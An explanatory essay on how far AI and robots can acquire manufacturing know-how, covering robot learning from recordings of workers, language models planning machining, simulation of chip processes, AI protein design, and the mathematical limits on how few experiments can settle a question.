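### A shift on the motor line

The robot ran on the live production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes and made 108 motors. It succeeded at 322 of 324 insert-and-solder operations, or 99.4%. Both failures happened because the system registered a cable as fully inserted before it was. Each motor has three cables, so the two failures could have spoiled two motors, or 1.9% of the output.

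The joints also looked good. Fifty people picked the two best-looking of six motors without knowing that the robot had soldered two of them. The robot's motors got 78% of the votes, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The robot took an average of 159 seconds per motor, and experienced workers took 141. The workers take a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes, which raises their average to 169 seconds. The robot slowed or stopped whenever somebody came close, and averaged 172 seconds over the whole run, so the two were about equally fast.

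This test is good evidence that a machine can take over a manual skill in real production from less than an hour of recordings. But the company was testing its own product, and the test lasted less than one shift. Engineers programmed the order of the steps by hand, and a person loaded the parts and took the motors away. The robot learned only to solder these cables, a small part of what an experienced solderer knows.

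### Cameras on workers' heads

Many factory jobs require the same basic skills, such as gripping a part without dropping it. Several companies are therefore training models on video of people doing all kinds of manual work, so that a robot will need fewer demonstrations of each new job. The people wear cameras on their heads. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), the Chinese journalist 易 reports that one garment factory pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear them. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India, had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her that the footage would train robots. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a researcher who studies technology's social effects calls such arrangements exploitation.

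In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of this kind of video from homes, shops and workshops. Software tracked 21 points on each hand and translated them into movements of a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways. The model learned to predict what the hands would do next. People then steered the robot by remote control to demonstrate each test task, usually 100 times. The tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

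With 1,000 hours of video, the robot's average score for task completion was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71, a gain of nearly 0.1 for each doubling. The model's error in predicting hand movements also fell by about the same amount with each doubling. Zheng and colleagues fit this error with the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

where D is the hours of video. As printed, the formula gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error, so the logarithm was perhaps meant to be to base 10.

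More video also helped in other experiments. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison that varied the human video from none to 7,831 hours and kept the robot data, amount of training and demonstrations the same. Success on four real-robot tasks rose with every increase in video. NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of video for GR00T 2, the robot model it introduced in November 2026. As the company increased the amount of video, the model's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*.

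In practice, a new task takes very little teaching. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. The robot succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA blog). Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it.

A 95% success rate is still low for a factory. If a job has 20 steps in a row and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. If each step matched the soldering robot's 99.4%, the whole job would succeed 89% of the time.

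A robot may be able to learn one narrow task from minutes of video rather than thousands of hours. For *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 minutes of a person in camera glasses doing each of four tasks. Trained on these recordings with no robot data, the robot succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. With 15 minutes per task, it succeeded 75% of the time. Spending the same time on remote-control demonstrations gave a success rate 41 percentage points lower.

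Most adults could do nearly all of these tasks without training, so the experiments show that robots can pick up ordinary dexterity from recordings of people. They don't yet show the same for a trade that takes years to learn. EgoScale's main robot hand was also built much like a human one, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises doubt about how well the method would work for a hand with a very different shape.

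### What the recordings leave out

A model can't learn to respond to something that nobody recorded. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on wrist movements but not finger movements. The robot using this model often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

Force and touch are harder to record than finger positions. A machinist's fingertip can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch that wouldn't show on video. An Indian data company told NPR that a robot trained on people who handle steel plates might grip a ceramic one hard enough to smash it. Neuromeka's cameras could barely distinguish a jammed cable from one that was going in, so its engineers put a force sensor under the motor. When the sensor registered too much force, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. Extra sensors can often record what cameras miss. A microphone, for example,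 might pick up the sound of the arc that a welder listens to. But somebody has to know that the sound matters, or record enough things at once to include it by luck.

Workers sometimes respond to things that happen away from the machine. Factory computers often log the readings on an operator's screen and each change the operator makes to the settings, so engineers could train a model to predict the next change without using a camera. But an operator may turn a furnace down because of an odd smell, or because the previous shift left a warning. The log would include the change but not the reason, and it wouldn't include what the operator would have done in an emergency that didn't happen.

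A model can also link the right action to the wrong cue. If a welder slows down wherever there is a gap under the joint, and somebody has marked the gaps with chalk, the model may learn to slow down at the chalk marks. It would then fail to slow down at unmarked gaps.

A model trained to imitate skilled workers copies their useless habits along with their useful ones. Some operators wait ten minutes for a pump to warm up because the wait protects the pump, and others because a supervisor once told them to. A model trained on either group will wait ten minutes. This may waste time, but copying everything can also preserve a detail that nobody has recognised as important, provided the sensors pick it up. Physicists did the same when they copied the TEA laser's short leads without knowing that the length mattered.

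### Learning about machining from text

Large language models have learned about manufacturing largely from text and pictures. In 2025 an AI researcher who used to work as a machinist tested how well they could plan a routine job by asking them to explain how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. The part was more than ten times as long as it was thick, with flat faces, threads and a few holes.

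Most of the models misread the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and found most of the features in about one attempt in four, but its plans were still unworkable. A typical plan was to clamp the part by one end, machine the other end, and then turn the clamp to drill a hole in the end still inside it.

Gemini's plans also didn't account for chatter, the vibration of a thin part against the cutting tool. When the researcher asked about it, Gemini suggested the textbook solution of supporting the free end, but the pressure of the support could easily bend brass this soft and thin. Machinists learn a better method from mentors. They start with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the metal they haven't reached yet holds the part steady. This goes against the usual guidelines, which may be why the models didn't suggest it. The method takes only a sentence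 to explain, so it is know-how but not tacit knowledge.

In 2026 the researcher tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and a preview of DeepSeek V4. They identified more of the features but were little or no better at the physical reasoning. DeepSeek's model, for example, correctly identified a hole running through the part from side to side, but proposed standing the part on end to drill it. The test has only one part and one judge, and stronger models have come out since.

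*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

General-purpose models have since started to control robots directly. According to 易, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a set of two-armed tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different benchmark. Those scores are respectable for models not built specifically for robots. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, which is too slow to catch a slipping cable. Moving objects is a different skill from planning how to machine them, so we can't tell from these scores whether the newest models would do better on the brass part.

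### Whether the data exist

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) offers a general explanation for failures like the machining plans. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, but that the data they would need to practise most tasks do not exist. The internet has plenty of descriptions of work and advice about it, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself.

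Reed argues that learning more from less data, which future systems are usually expected to do, doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, since developers can't tell whether a simulated skill is real unless they check it against the actual task. He expects most of the missing data to come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive.

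For skills that people already have, a simpler solution is to record them, which a company can start doing at any time, before any AI can do the job. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video from up to 600,000 people in two years (易), or about 17 hours each. In one 40-hour week, ten thousand people could record as much video as NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that a start-up founded by former Meta researchers already pays gig workers to film physical work and has three leading AI laboratories among its customers.

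Reed is right about what was available, but he seems to underestimate how quickly companies can record common manual work. His argument is stronger for rare skills. If a fault occurs once a year in each plant, and a model needs 30 examples of someone fixing it, a company with five plants will have to record for six years. Sharing recordings with other companies would be faster, but the know-how gives each company an edge over the others.

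Recordings of work may also not show how the product held up. A video of somebody soldering a joint doesn't show whether the joint cracked a year later. Neuromeka could test each motor within minutes, yet both of its failures came from misjudging whether a cable was inserted. For products that fail slowly, engineers would have to match each recording to a repair record that may not exist yet.

Companies also have to start recording skilled workers before they leave. Cameras in the original Fogbank plant would have captured much of the workers' know-how, though probably not the need for the impurity.

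### Doing better than the workers

A model that only matched skilled workers would still be valuable, because a company could copy it to any number of similar robots. TSMC, by comparison, had to send experienced people from Taiwan to install equipment in Arizona. But imitation alone yields at best the know-how the workers already had, plus whatever one can infer by combining the know-how of many workers.

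Pooling can add quite a lot. Suppose that 25 operators each judge the right temperature for an oven. Their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and they all aim 4 degrees too high because they took the same training course. One operator's typical error is

√(4² + 10²) = 10.8 degrees

while the typical error of their average is

√(4² + 10²/25) = 4.5 degrees.

A model trained on all 25 operators could therefore do much better than most of them. But adding more operators would never bring the error below 4 degrees, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody makes.

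Pooling results can also show which habits matter. If some plants warm up a pump for ten minutes and others for two, and the pumps last equally long, the longer wait probably does nothing. At Toyota, a model trained on the paint trials from every launch might have spared later teams some of their own trials. In these cases the model would be drawing conclusions from existing results that no one had yet drawn.

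A robot can also surpass its teachers by practising, which means trying variations and keeping what works. According to Docca, the company MicroAGI is using this method in simulation to teach GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables. Practice on real equipment is a form of experiment, so it takes time and materials. Simulated practice avoids this, but how well it works depends on how closely the simulation matches a real cable.

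Recordings of experienced engineers might similarly teach a model which recipe to try next, but somebody would still have to try it.

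## Whether the missing facts can be computed instead of measured

If engineers could calculate how a new recipe would turn out, they wouldn't have to try it. The argument that they could starts from physics. Everything in a factory consists of electrons and atomic nuclei, and physicists have known the laws that govern these under ordinary conditions for about a century. No furnace or etching machine comes near the conditions where those laws are in doubt. If the laws determine how a film will grow, the missing facts could in principle be calculated, and engineers run trials only because their software isn't good enough yet.

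Some of these calculations have become possible. Chemists can now compute ritonavir's second crystal form, which nobody could have done in 1996. A much better reasoner could presumably do more of these calculations, though perhaps not all.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has made the best-known argument that thinking can substitute for data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in a code that carries a picture from another universe. A new picture arrives every ten years, and people, who are cleverer on average than we are, spend the decade working on it. By the fifth picture, they have worked out enough of the other universe's physics that the picture looks almost exactly as they expected.

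Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's.

This sounds wild, but the mathematics of evidence does leave a lot of room. As Yudkowsky notes, one bit of data, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Suppose a new process has 50 settings with ten possible values each, and only one of the 10⁵⁰ combinations works. Finding it takes at least

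log₂(10⁵⁰) = 166 bits

and a wafer with 300 chips gives 300 pass-or-fail results. In practice a bad recipe would probably kill all 300 chips, and 300 identical results say very little. Still, engineers use far more data than this limit requires.

In *Einstein's Speed*, from the same year, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein had almost no data on gravity that Newton's theory couldn't explain. By this account, Einstein looked at what the other laws of physics had in common, asked what a law of gravity of the same kind would be, and used the odd drift in Mercury's orbit only to check the answer. A reader objected that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on a wrong version of the theory, and gave it up partly because it predicted only half of Mercury's drift. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The essay also advises against relying on this sort of reasoning unless experiments are very costly or dangerous,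 and in a chip factory they are very costly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they take the fairly moderate position that a civilisation of very fast thinkers would still have to wait for some experiments. They compare fast thinking to swapping a horse for a car on a three-hour shopping trip. If two of those hours are spent travelling and the car is ten times as fast, the trip still takes 1 hour and 12 minutes, because the shopping takes as long as before.

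They expect the waiting to shrink, though, because thought can replace some tests. Earlier observations may already contain the answer, or a designer can list the ten most likely answers and build something that works under any of them, without testing which is right. Their example is the GPS satellites, which they say carried two clock programs, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Most of their other suggestions would make tests faster or more informative but wouldn't replace them.

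However, general relativity is a poor model for a factory problem because it is a single law that holds everywhere, so data from anywhere can help to find it. Engineers in a chip fab already know the relevant laws and want to know what will happen under those laws in one particular furnace.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the opposing case in his 2008 blog post *Thinkism*, named for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He argues that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works from the existing literature, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by contemplating past experiments, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real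 cells, which takes as long as the real cells take.

Kelly is persuasive about the need to wait for experiments, but he understates how much thought alone can do. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider. That may be true of undiscovered particles, where the laws are in doubt, but it doesn't apply to a furnace. In one step of the scenario he mocks, an AI solves the protein folding problem. Twelve years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most natural proteins well. Kelly could cite this result too, because AlphaFold 2 had learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

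Calculations fail for different reasons. The exact calculation may be too large to do, nobody may have measured the state that the process starts from, or the model may leave out something that nobody knew to include. Greater intelligence helps with some of these problems much more than with others, so a general argument about thinking won't settle whether the missing facts can be computed.

### When the calculation is too large

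A computational physicist who disagrees with Yudkowsky has explained the size problem with an example from semiconductors. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines such things as the colour of an LED. In principle the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives the answer. But every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. If a physicist divides space into K points in each direction, the exact description of N electrons takes about

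K^(3N)

numbers. A single unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine, has 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, that makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and this only describes the electrons without solving anything.

Physicists therefore use approximations. A common cheap one treats the electrons around any point as an even soup. It often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A better method, called GW, costs far more as the number of electrons grows. The physicist gives these rough times for a 128-core computer:

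| Electrons | Cheap method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a 2006 comparison, even the most careful version of the GW method got the band gaps of diamond and zinc oxide wrong by 8% and 11%, respectively.

The computing time for GW rises with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time. A better method could help much more, and a greater intelligence ought to be good at finding one. One brute-force description needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, but that doesn't prove there is no shortcut. The physicist is right that nobody can be sure a good enough shortcut exists for every property, but the ritonavir calculation shows that chemists keep finding them.

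A designer can also pick a process whose result doesn't depend on the details. Engineers don't simulate the atoms in a bridge, since they can allow for the uncertainty with a thicker beam. Chipmakers have less room to do this because their process windows have tended to shrink.

It takes an invented example to see how accurate a calculation would have to be. The speed of a chemical reaction is roughly proportional to

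exp(−E / RT)

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to get over. Suppose this reaction sets how fast a film grows at 900 degrees Celsius, where RT is 9.75 kilojoules per mole, and a chemist's value for E is wrong by 5 kilojoules per mole. The predicted growth rate is then off by a factor of exp(5/9.75), or 1.67. To get it within 2%, the chemist would need E to within 0.2 kilojoules per mole. What chemists call "chemical accuracy" is about 4.

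One measurement makes the calculation much more accurate. If the engineers grow a single film at 900 degrees and scale the calculation to match it, they can use the same wrong barrier to predict the growth rate at 910 degrees to within half a percent. At 1,000 degrees the error is about 4%. Rough theory and a little data can together predict a lot that neither could alone, provided that the same reaction controls the growth at every temperature.

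### When nobody has measured the starting state

The same physicist points out that even an exact solution of the equation couldn't give the band gap of a particular block of silicon without the block's impurities, temperature and pressure. In a factory, the starting state includes worn parts, small leaks and residue from the last batch on the chamber walls. Very small amounts can matter, as when a trace of oxygen slowed graphene growth fivefold.

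No amount of intelligence can tell two machines apart by thought alone if their records are identical. Suppose two furnaces have the same records, but one has a tiny leak that makes its films grow differently. Anyone who works only from the records has to make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong about at least one. A good reasoner might work out that one furnace in ten leaks, which is useful, but couldn't tell from the records which furnaces those are.

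Yudkowsky himself agrees, writing that a bit of data can carry no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The physicist's example is a password that is the name of their first cat. If a near-stranger named the cat twenty years ago, an AI won't deduce the name from a week of conversation.

Most things in a factory do leave traces, though. A leak might change how hard the vacuum pump works, and a reasoner that could recognise the pattern might find it in logs the factory already keeps. Chip makers use a modest version of this called virtual metrology, in which software estimates a property such as film thickness from the machine's sensor readings, so that nobody has to measure every wafer. The method still needs some measurements, because the software has to learn how the readings relate to thickness from wafers that somebody measured.

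A better reasoner could also identify which of a thousand possible measurements are worth making. If the machine already exists, a missing measurement may not cause a long delay, since measuring a running furnace is far quicker than a full trial. The delay is harder to avoid when the condition to be measured arises only from running the new process, such as the coating that a new gas leaves on the chamber walls after a thousand wafers.

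Engineers sometimes try to remove an unknown instead of measuring it, as the graphene team did by purifying its gases. But the team first had to suspect oxygen, and it still had to measure what the purifiers left behind.

### When the model leaves something out

A simulation contains only what somebody put into it. If engineers had simulated Fogbank from its original recipe, for example, they would have left out the vital impurity.

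Greater intelligence should help a good deal in working out missing facts without measuring them. The designers von Hippel and Tyre studied had the information to foresee ten of the surprises they met, and a reasoner that could patiently consider every property of a circuit board might have caught many of those ten.

In theory, a simulation of every atom would leave nothing out, so it would include the effect of an impurity even if nobody had thought about it. But this is hopeless for anything the size of a furnace, because the simulation would be too large and somebody would first have to find out where all the atoms were, including the impurity's.

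Anyone who uses a smaller model has to decide when to stop looking for omissions, but its predictions look just as precise when something is missing. People usually discover an omission when a prediction fails on a real wafer, so even the owner of an excellent simulator has reason to run some checks. They can run fewer as the simulator's predictions prove correct on similar materials.

### Simulated wafers

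Chip makers already do a great deal of simulation with physics-based software called technology computer-aided design (TCAD). A process simulator computes the structure that a manufacturing step will leave, such as the shape of an etched trench. A device simulator then computes how current will flow through a transistor with that structure. The equations cover the movement of charge, the chemistry of the gases and the ions hitting the surface. Engineers typically adjust constants in these equations, such as how likely an ion is to knock an atom loose, until the output matches real wafers.

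A typical three-dimensional etching simulation takes about 1.8 hours of processor time, so a study of several hundred recipes can take weeks. In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a simpler, two-dimensional simulator. They simulated 918 combinations of chamber pressure, the power of two electrodes, and the flow of two gases. Each simulation took about 1,300 seconds and produced 20 pictures of the trench as it deepened. They trained the network on 734 of the combinations, and on the other 184 its typical error was 1.6% in trench depth and 1.4 degrees in wall angle.

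The model produces a picture in 39 milliseconds, but it needs the first ten pictures of an etch to predict the last ten. If the simulator supplies the first ten, a new recipe still takes around eleven minutes, and the model saves only about half the simulation time.

The bigger limitation is that the network learned from simulated trenches, so it will repeat any mistake the simulator makes. Lu and colleagues also tested it on electron-microscope pictures of real trenches. On a scale where 1 means two pictures are identical, its predictions scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.992 for simulated trenches. They call this result encouraging but initial, which seems right. Networks like this one only reduce the amount of computation needed.

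Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* that progress in chips will increasingly depend on how much physical testing companies can replace with trustworthy predictions. One of their examples is chip packaging, where parts warp as they heat and cool. Engineers combine a physical simulation with machine learning to predict the warping from limited data, then adjust the design without building every version.

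Their article is an argument about where the industry is heading, and it doesn't measure how many trials a fab has saved. They want simulation to take over the exploring, with physical wafer runs "reduced to sparse, information-rich probes for calibration and validation". That would be a big change from a ramp in which everything on the line is an experiment, but engineers would still wait a full cycle time for the final check.

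### Proteins that might bind

Protein design gives a clearer count of how often predictions are correct, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once and each one either works or doesn't. The usual task is to design a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A protein picked at random would almost never stick to the target.

OpenAI announced on 24 November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design such proteins with reasoning and ordinary code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes to fit five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). RFdiffusion, a specialised design program,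 had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though on a somewhat different set of targets.

A 10.9% success rate is impressive for prediction, since a team that tests 26 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But all 322 designs had passed the computer screening, including the 287 that failed in the laboratory. OpenAI had no reason to send designs it knew would fail, so the software evidently could not tell the two groups apart.

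The average also hides large differences between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. If each target got an equal share of the designs, the success rates were about 28% and 1.6%. At the lower rate, a team would need about 190 designs for the same 95% chance. A drug that binds its target must also be stable, be safe and not affect other proteins, and each of these requirements needs its own tests.

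The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. In a second round, they redesigned the loops that nanobodies (small antibody fragments) use to grip a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Similarly, once engineers had grown the film at 900 degrees, the result of a small change was much easier to predict than the first result had been. The redesign may also have been easier because some parts of a loop can probably change without affecting the grip.

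Anthropic had a similar success in August, when Claude's designs produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The choice of software to screen the designs also relied on laboratory results. Anthropic chose it by checking how well it picked out the 391 proteins that had bound in tests of 3,532 earlier designs. A sixteenth target clumped together under the test conditions and gave no usable reading, so the team learned nothing about binding from the 120 designs for it.

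Some problems in biology still take a huge number of tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often judge an idea without a physical experiment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The recipe mixes many ingredients, including the contents of broken-up cells, which nobody can list completely. GPT-5 cut the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier result from Stanford. According to Scientific American, the laboratory had to make and test more than 36,000 different mixtures over two months. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and a stronger one might need fewer tests.

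## How far better-chosen experiments can cut their number

The automated laboratory that GPT-5 directed could try 36,000 mixtures because it made about 600 a day. A chip factory can't test on that scale. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, estimate that testing one etching recipe costs more than $1,000. At that rate, 36,000 tests would cost more than $36 million for just one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Engineers usually develop such a step by testing about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes.

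An AI system that chose its trials better might need fewer than a hundred. It would still need some minimum number, because each result can rule out only some of the remaining possibilities.

### The counting limit

Suppose a trial can end in m ways that engineers can tell apart. After n trials, they will have seen one of at most mⁿ sequences of results. If there were N possible explanations at the start and N is larger than mⁿ, at least two of the explanations lead to the same sequence, and the engineers can't tell which is right. To be sure of the answer, they need mⁿ to be at least N, which means

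n ≥ log₂(N) / log₂(m)

In other words, a trial with m outcomes gives at most log₂(m) bits of information, and a pass/fail trial gives at most one.

In an invented example, a plant takes over a working process, changes 100 details, and finds that its wafers fail. Three of the changes are to blame, and any one of them is enough to ruin a wafer. The number of possible sets of three is

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700

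and log₂(161,700) is 17.3. Even a perfect experimenter would need 18 pass/fail trials to be certain of finding the right set.

An engineer who went back to the old process and tried the changes one at a time would need about 76 trials on average to find all three culprits. Each trial would give only about 0.2 bits of information, because the engineer would already expect it to pass. A better first trial would make about 20 of the changes at once, which gives the wafers an even chance of failing. A pass would clear all 20 changes, and a failure would mean that they include at least one culprit.

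Mathematicians call this kind of search group testing. According to *Group Testing* (2019), the lower limit on the number of trials is the same whether the experimenter chooses each trial after seeing the last result or plans them all beforehand, but choosing them one at a time makes it easier to get close to that limit. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) reports that the number of trials in a step-by-step search grows roughly in proportion to the number of culprits, while in a fixed plan that must always find them it grows closer to the square of that number. A fab that runs 50 trials side by side therefore saves waiting time but may use more wafers.

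Engineers who run fewer trials than the limit have to guess. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that their best possible chance of being right falls exponentially with the number of missing trials. In the example, n trials can distinguish at most 2ⁿ of the 161,700 sets, so the chance is at most 81% after 17 trials, 41% after 16 and 0.6% after 10.

Even a superintelligence that started with the same 161,700 possibilities would need the same 18 trials. To need fewer, it would have to start with fewer possibilities or learn more from each trial.

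### What know-how is worth

If a veteran can narrow the 100 suspects to 20, only 1,140 sets of three remain, and the limit falls from 18 trials to 11. Old records and calculations can also rule out suspects before engineers use any wafers.

The veteran may be wrong, though. If one of the culprits isn't among the 20, then trials that cover only those 20 will miss it. Engineers can protect themselves by treating the list as likely instead of certain. Suppose such lists are right four times in five. The information they need is then

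0.8 × 10.2 + 0.2 × 17.3 + 0.7 = 12.3 bits

where 10.2 bits identify the set if the list is right, 17.3 bits identify it if the list is wrong, and 0.7 bits settle which of these is the case. So they need at least 12.3 pass/fail trials on average. That is still much closer to 11 than to 18, so even a fallible expert is worth several trials. An AI system that had read every report a company ever wrote might narrow the list further than any one veteran could.

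### Learning more from each trial

A useful trial gives the least information when its only possible results are pass and fail. If wafers fail in eight recognisably different ways, each trial can give three bits, and the limit for the 100 changes drops from 18 trials to 6. This is one reason engineers look for bull's-eyes and bad rims on their wafer maps. Bohn and Lapré explain that most chip designs also include special test structures, which let engineers measure the electrical properties of important layers within days.

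The most valuable measurements predict the final result early. Bohn and Lapré give an example from medicine. HIV can take many years to cause AIDS, so trials of treatments were very slow until the early 1990s, when new tests could measure the amount of virus in the blood. To find out whether this amount predicted the course of the disease, researchers tested stored blood plasma that 1,600 patients had given ten years earlier, so they didn't have to wait ten years for the answer. Of the patients with readings below 500, more than 99% had survived for six years, compared with 30% of those with readings above 30,000. Researchers could then judge a treatment in months.

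An early measurement can also mislead. The diabetes drug Avandia controlled blood glucose, which doctors take as a good sign that a treatment is working. But it also caused serious heart problems, and Bohn and Lapré cite an estimate that patients who took it had 64% higher odds of dying from heart or circulatory disease.

Manufacturers run the same risk when they experiment somewhere more convenient than the factory. At Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire, findings from the central laboratories on average slowed the factories' learning, because the laboratories differed too much from a full-scale plant. Bekaert ran most of its experiments on a production line set aside for them inside its home factory.

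### Accidental variation

The counting limit assumes that a trial always gives the same result, but yields vary from wafer to wafer even when the recipe stays the same. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of σ, and a new recipe raises the yield by δ. The engineers run n wafers with each recipe and compare the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

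By the usual convention, they accept a 5% risk of mistaking an accident for a real effect and a 20% risk of missing a real one. This works if δ is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If σ is 10 percentage points, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 178 wafers per recipe, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 1,600. Comparing two recipes at 1,600 wafers each would use more than half a month's output at a small fab. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, plans to begin volume production with about 6,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

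Ordinary trials are far smaller. With the same variation, a batch of 24 wafers split 14 to 10, like the one in Bohn and Lapré's example, would detect a 3-point gain only about one time in ten. Roger Bohn studied five chip plants for *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995) and found that most would miss a 3% gain in yield more than a fifth of the time. A 3% gain is valuable in this industry, so these plants were probably rejecting good ideas.

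Engineers may also have been adopting useless ideas. Suppose they test 100 ideas with 24 wafers each, and ten of the ideas would raise the yield by 3 points while the rest do nothing. They would see about one real success and two flukes. If 50 of the ideas were good, they would see about five real successes and one fluke. An apparent success is therefore more likely to be real when the ideas are better, so know-how or a well-informed AI system could also save wafers by improving the choice of ideas to test. Bohn and Lapré note that most ideas for improving a mature process make it worse.

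Engineers can also reduce the variation if they can measure the effect of a change right after the layer they changed. If all 30 layers of a chip contribute equally to the variance in yield, one layer contributes a thirtieth of it. Engineers would then need about 6 wafers per recipe instead of 178, provided that the early measurement predicts the final yield.

Engineers can also save wafers by testing several changes in the same trial. Testing seven changes separately, each with 178 wafers for the old recipe and 178 for the new, would take 2,492 wafers. With a fractional factorial design, they could use 360 wafers in eight groups of 45 and give each group a different combination of the changes. With the right combinations, each change is present in four groups and absent from the other four, so every comparison uses all 360 wafers. However, this design assumes that the effects simply add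 up. If two changes help only when made together, the engineers may credit the gain to a third change that did not contribute to it.

A large trial is also affordable if the fab can sell the wafers. In "evolutionary operation", engineers use normal production as the trial, making changes so small that the product is still good. Statisticians proposed this for factories decades ago, but Bohn and Lapré found little sign that factories had used it. The method has become common on the internet, where Google can detect an improvement of one part in 10,000 by running a trial on 1% of its searches. In a fab, it works better late in a ramp than at the start, when there isn't yet a good product to preserve.

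### Letting software choose the next trial

When each trial is expensive, researchers often let software choose the next one by a method called Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any recipe that nobody has tried, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is small near recipes already tried and large far away from them. The software then scores the untried recipes and picks the best. If the aim is to make some quantity as low as possible, one common score is

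μ − κ·s

where μ is the predicted result, s is its uncertainty, and κ sets how strongly the software favours the unknown. The lowest score wins.

Suppose the model predicts 250 defects for recipe A, give or take 10, and 270 for recipe B, give or take 50. With κ set to 2, A scores 230 and B scores 170, so the software tries B. B will probably produce more defects than A, but it has a better chance of producing far fewer than 250, and the result will improve the model where its predictions are uncertain.

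Kanarik and colleagues at the chip-equipment maker Lam Research tested three versions of this method against people in 2023. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide, using a simulator instead of real equipment. For each recipe, players chose 11 settings, such as pressures, powers and gas flows, and got back six measurements of the hole and a picture of it. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The winner was whoever met all six targets at the lowest cost.

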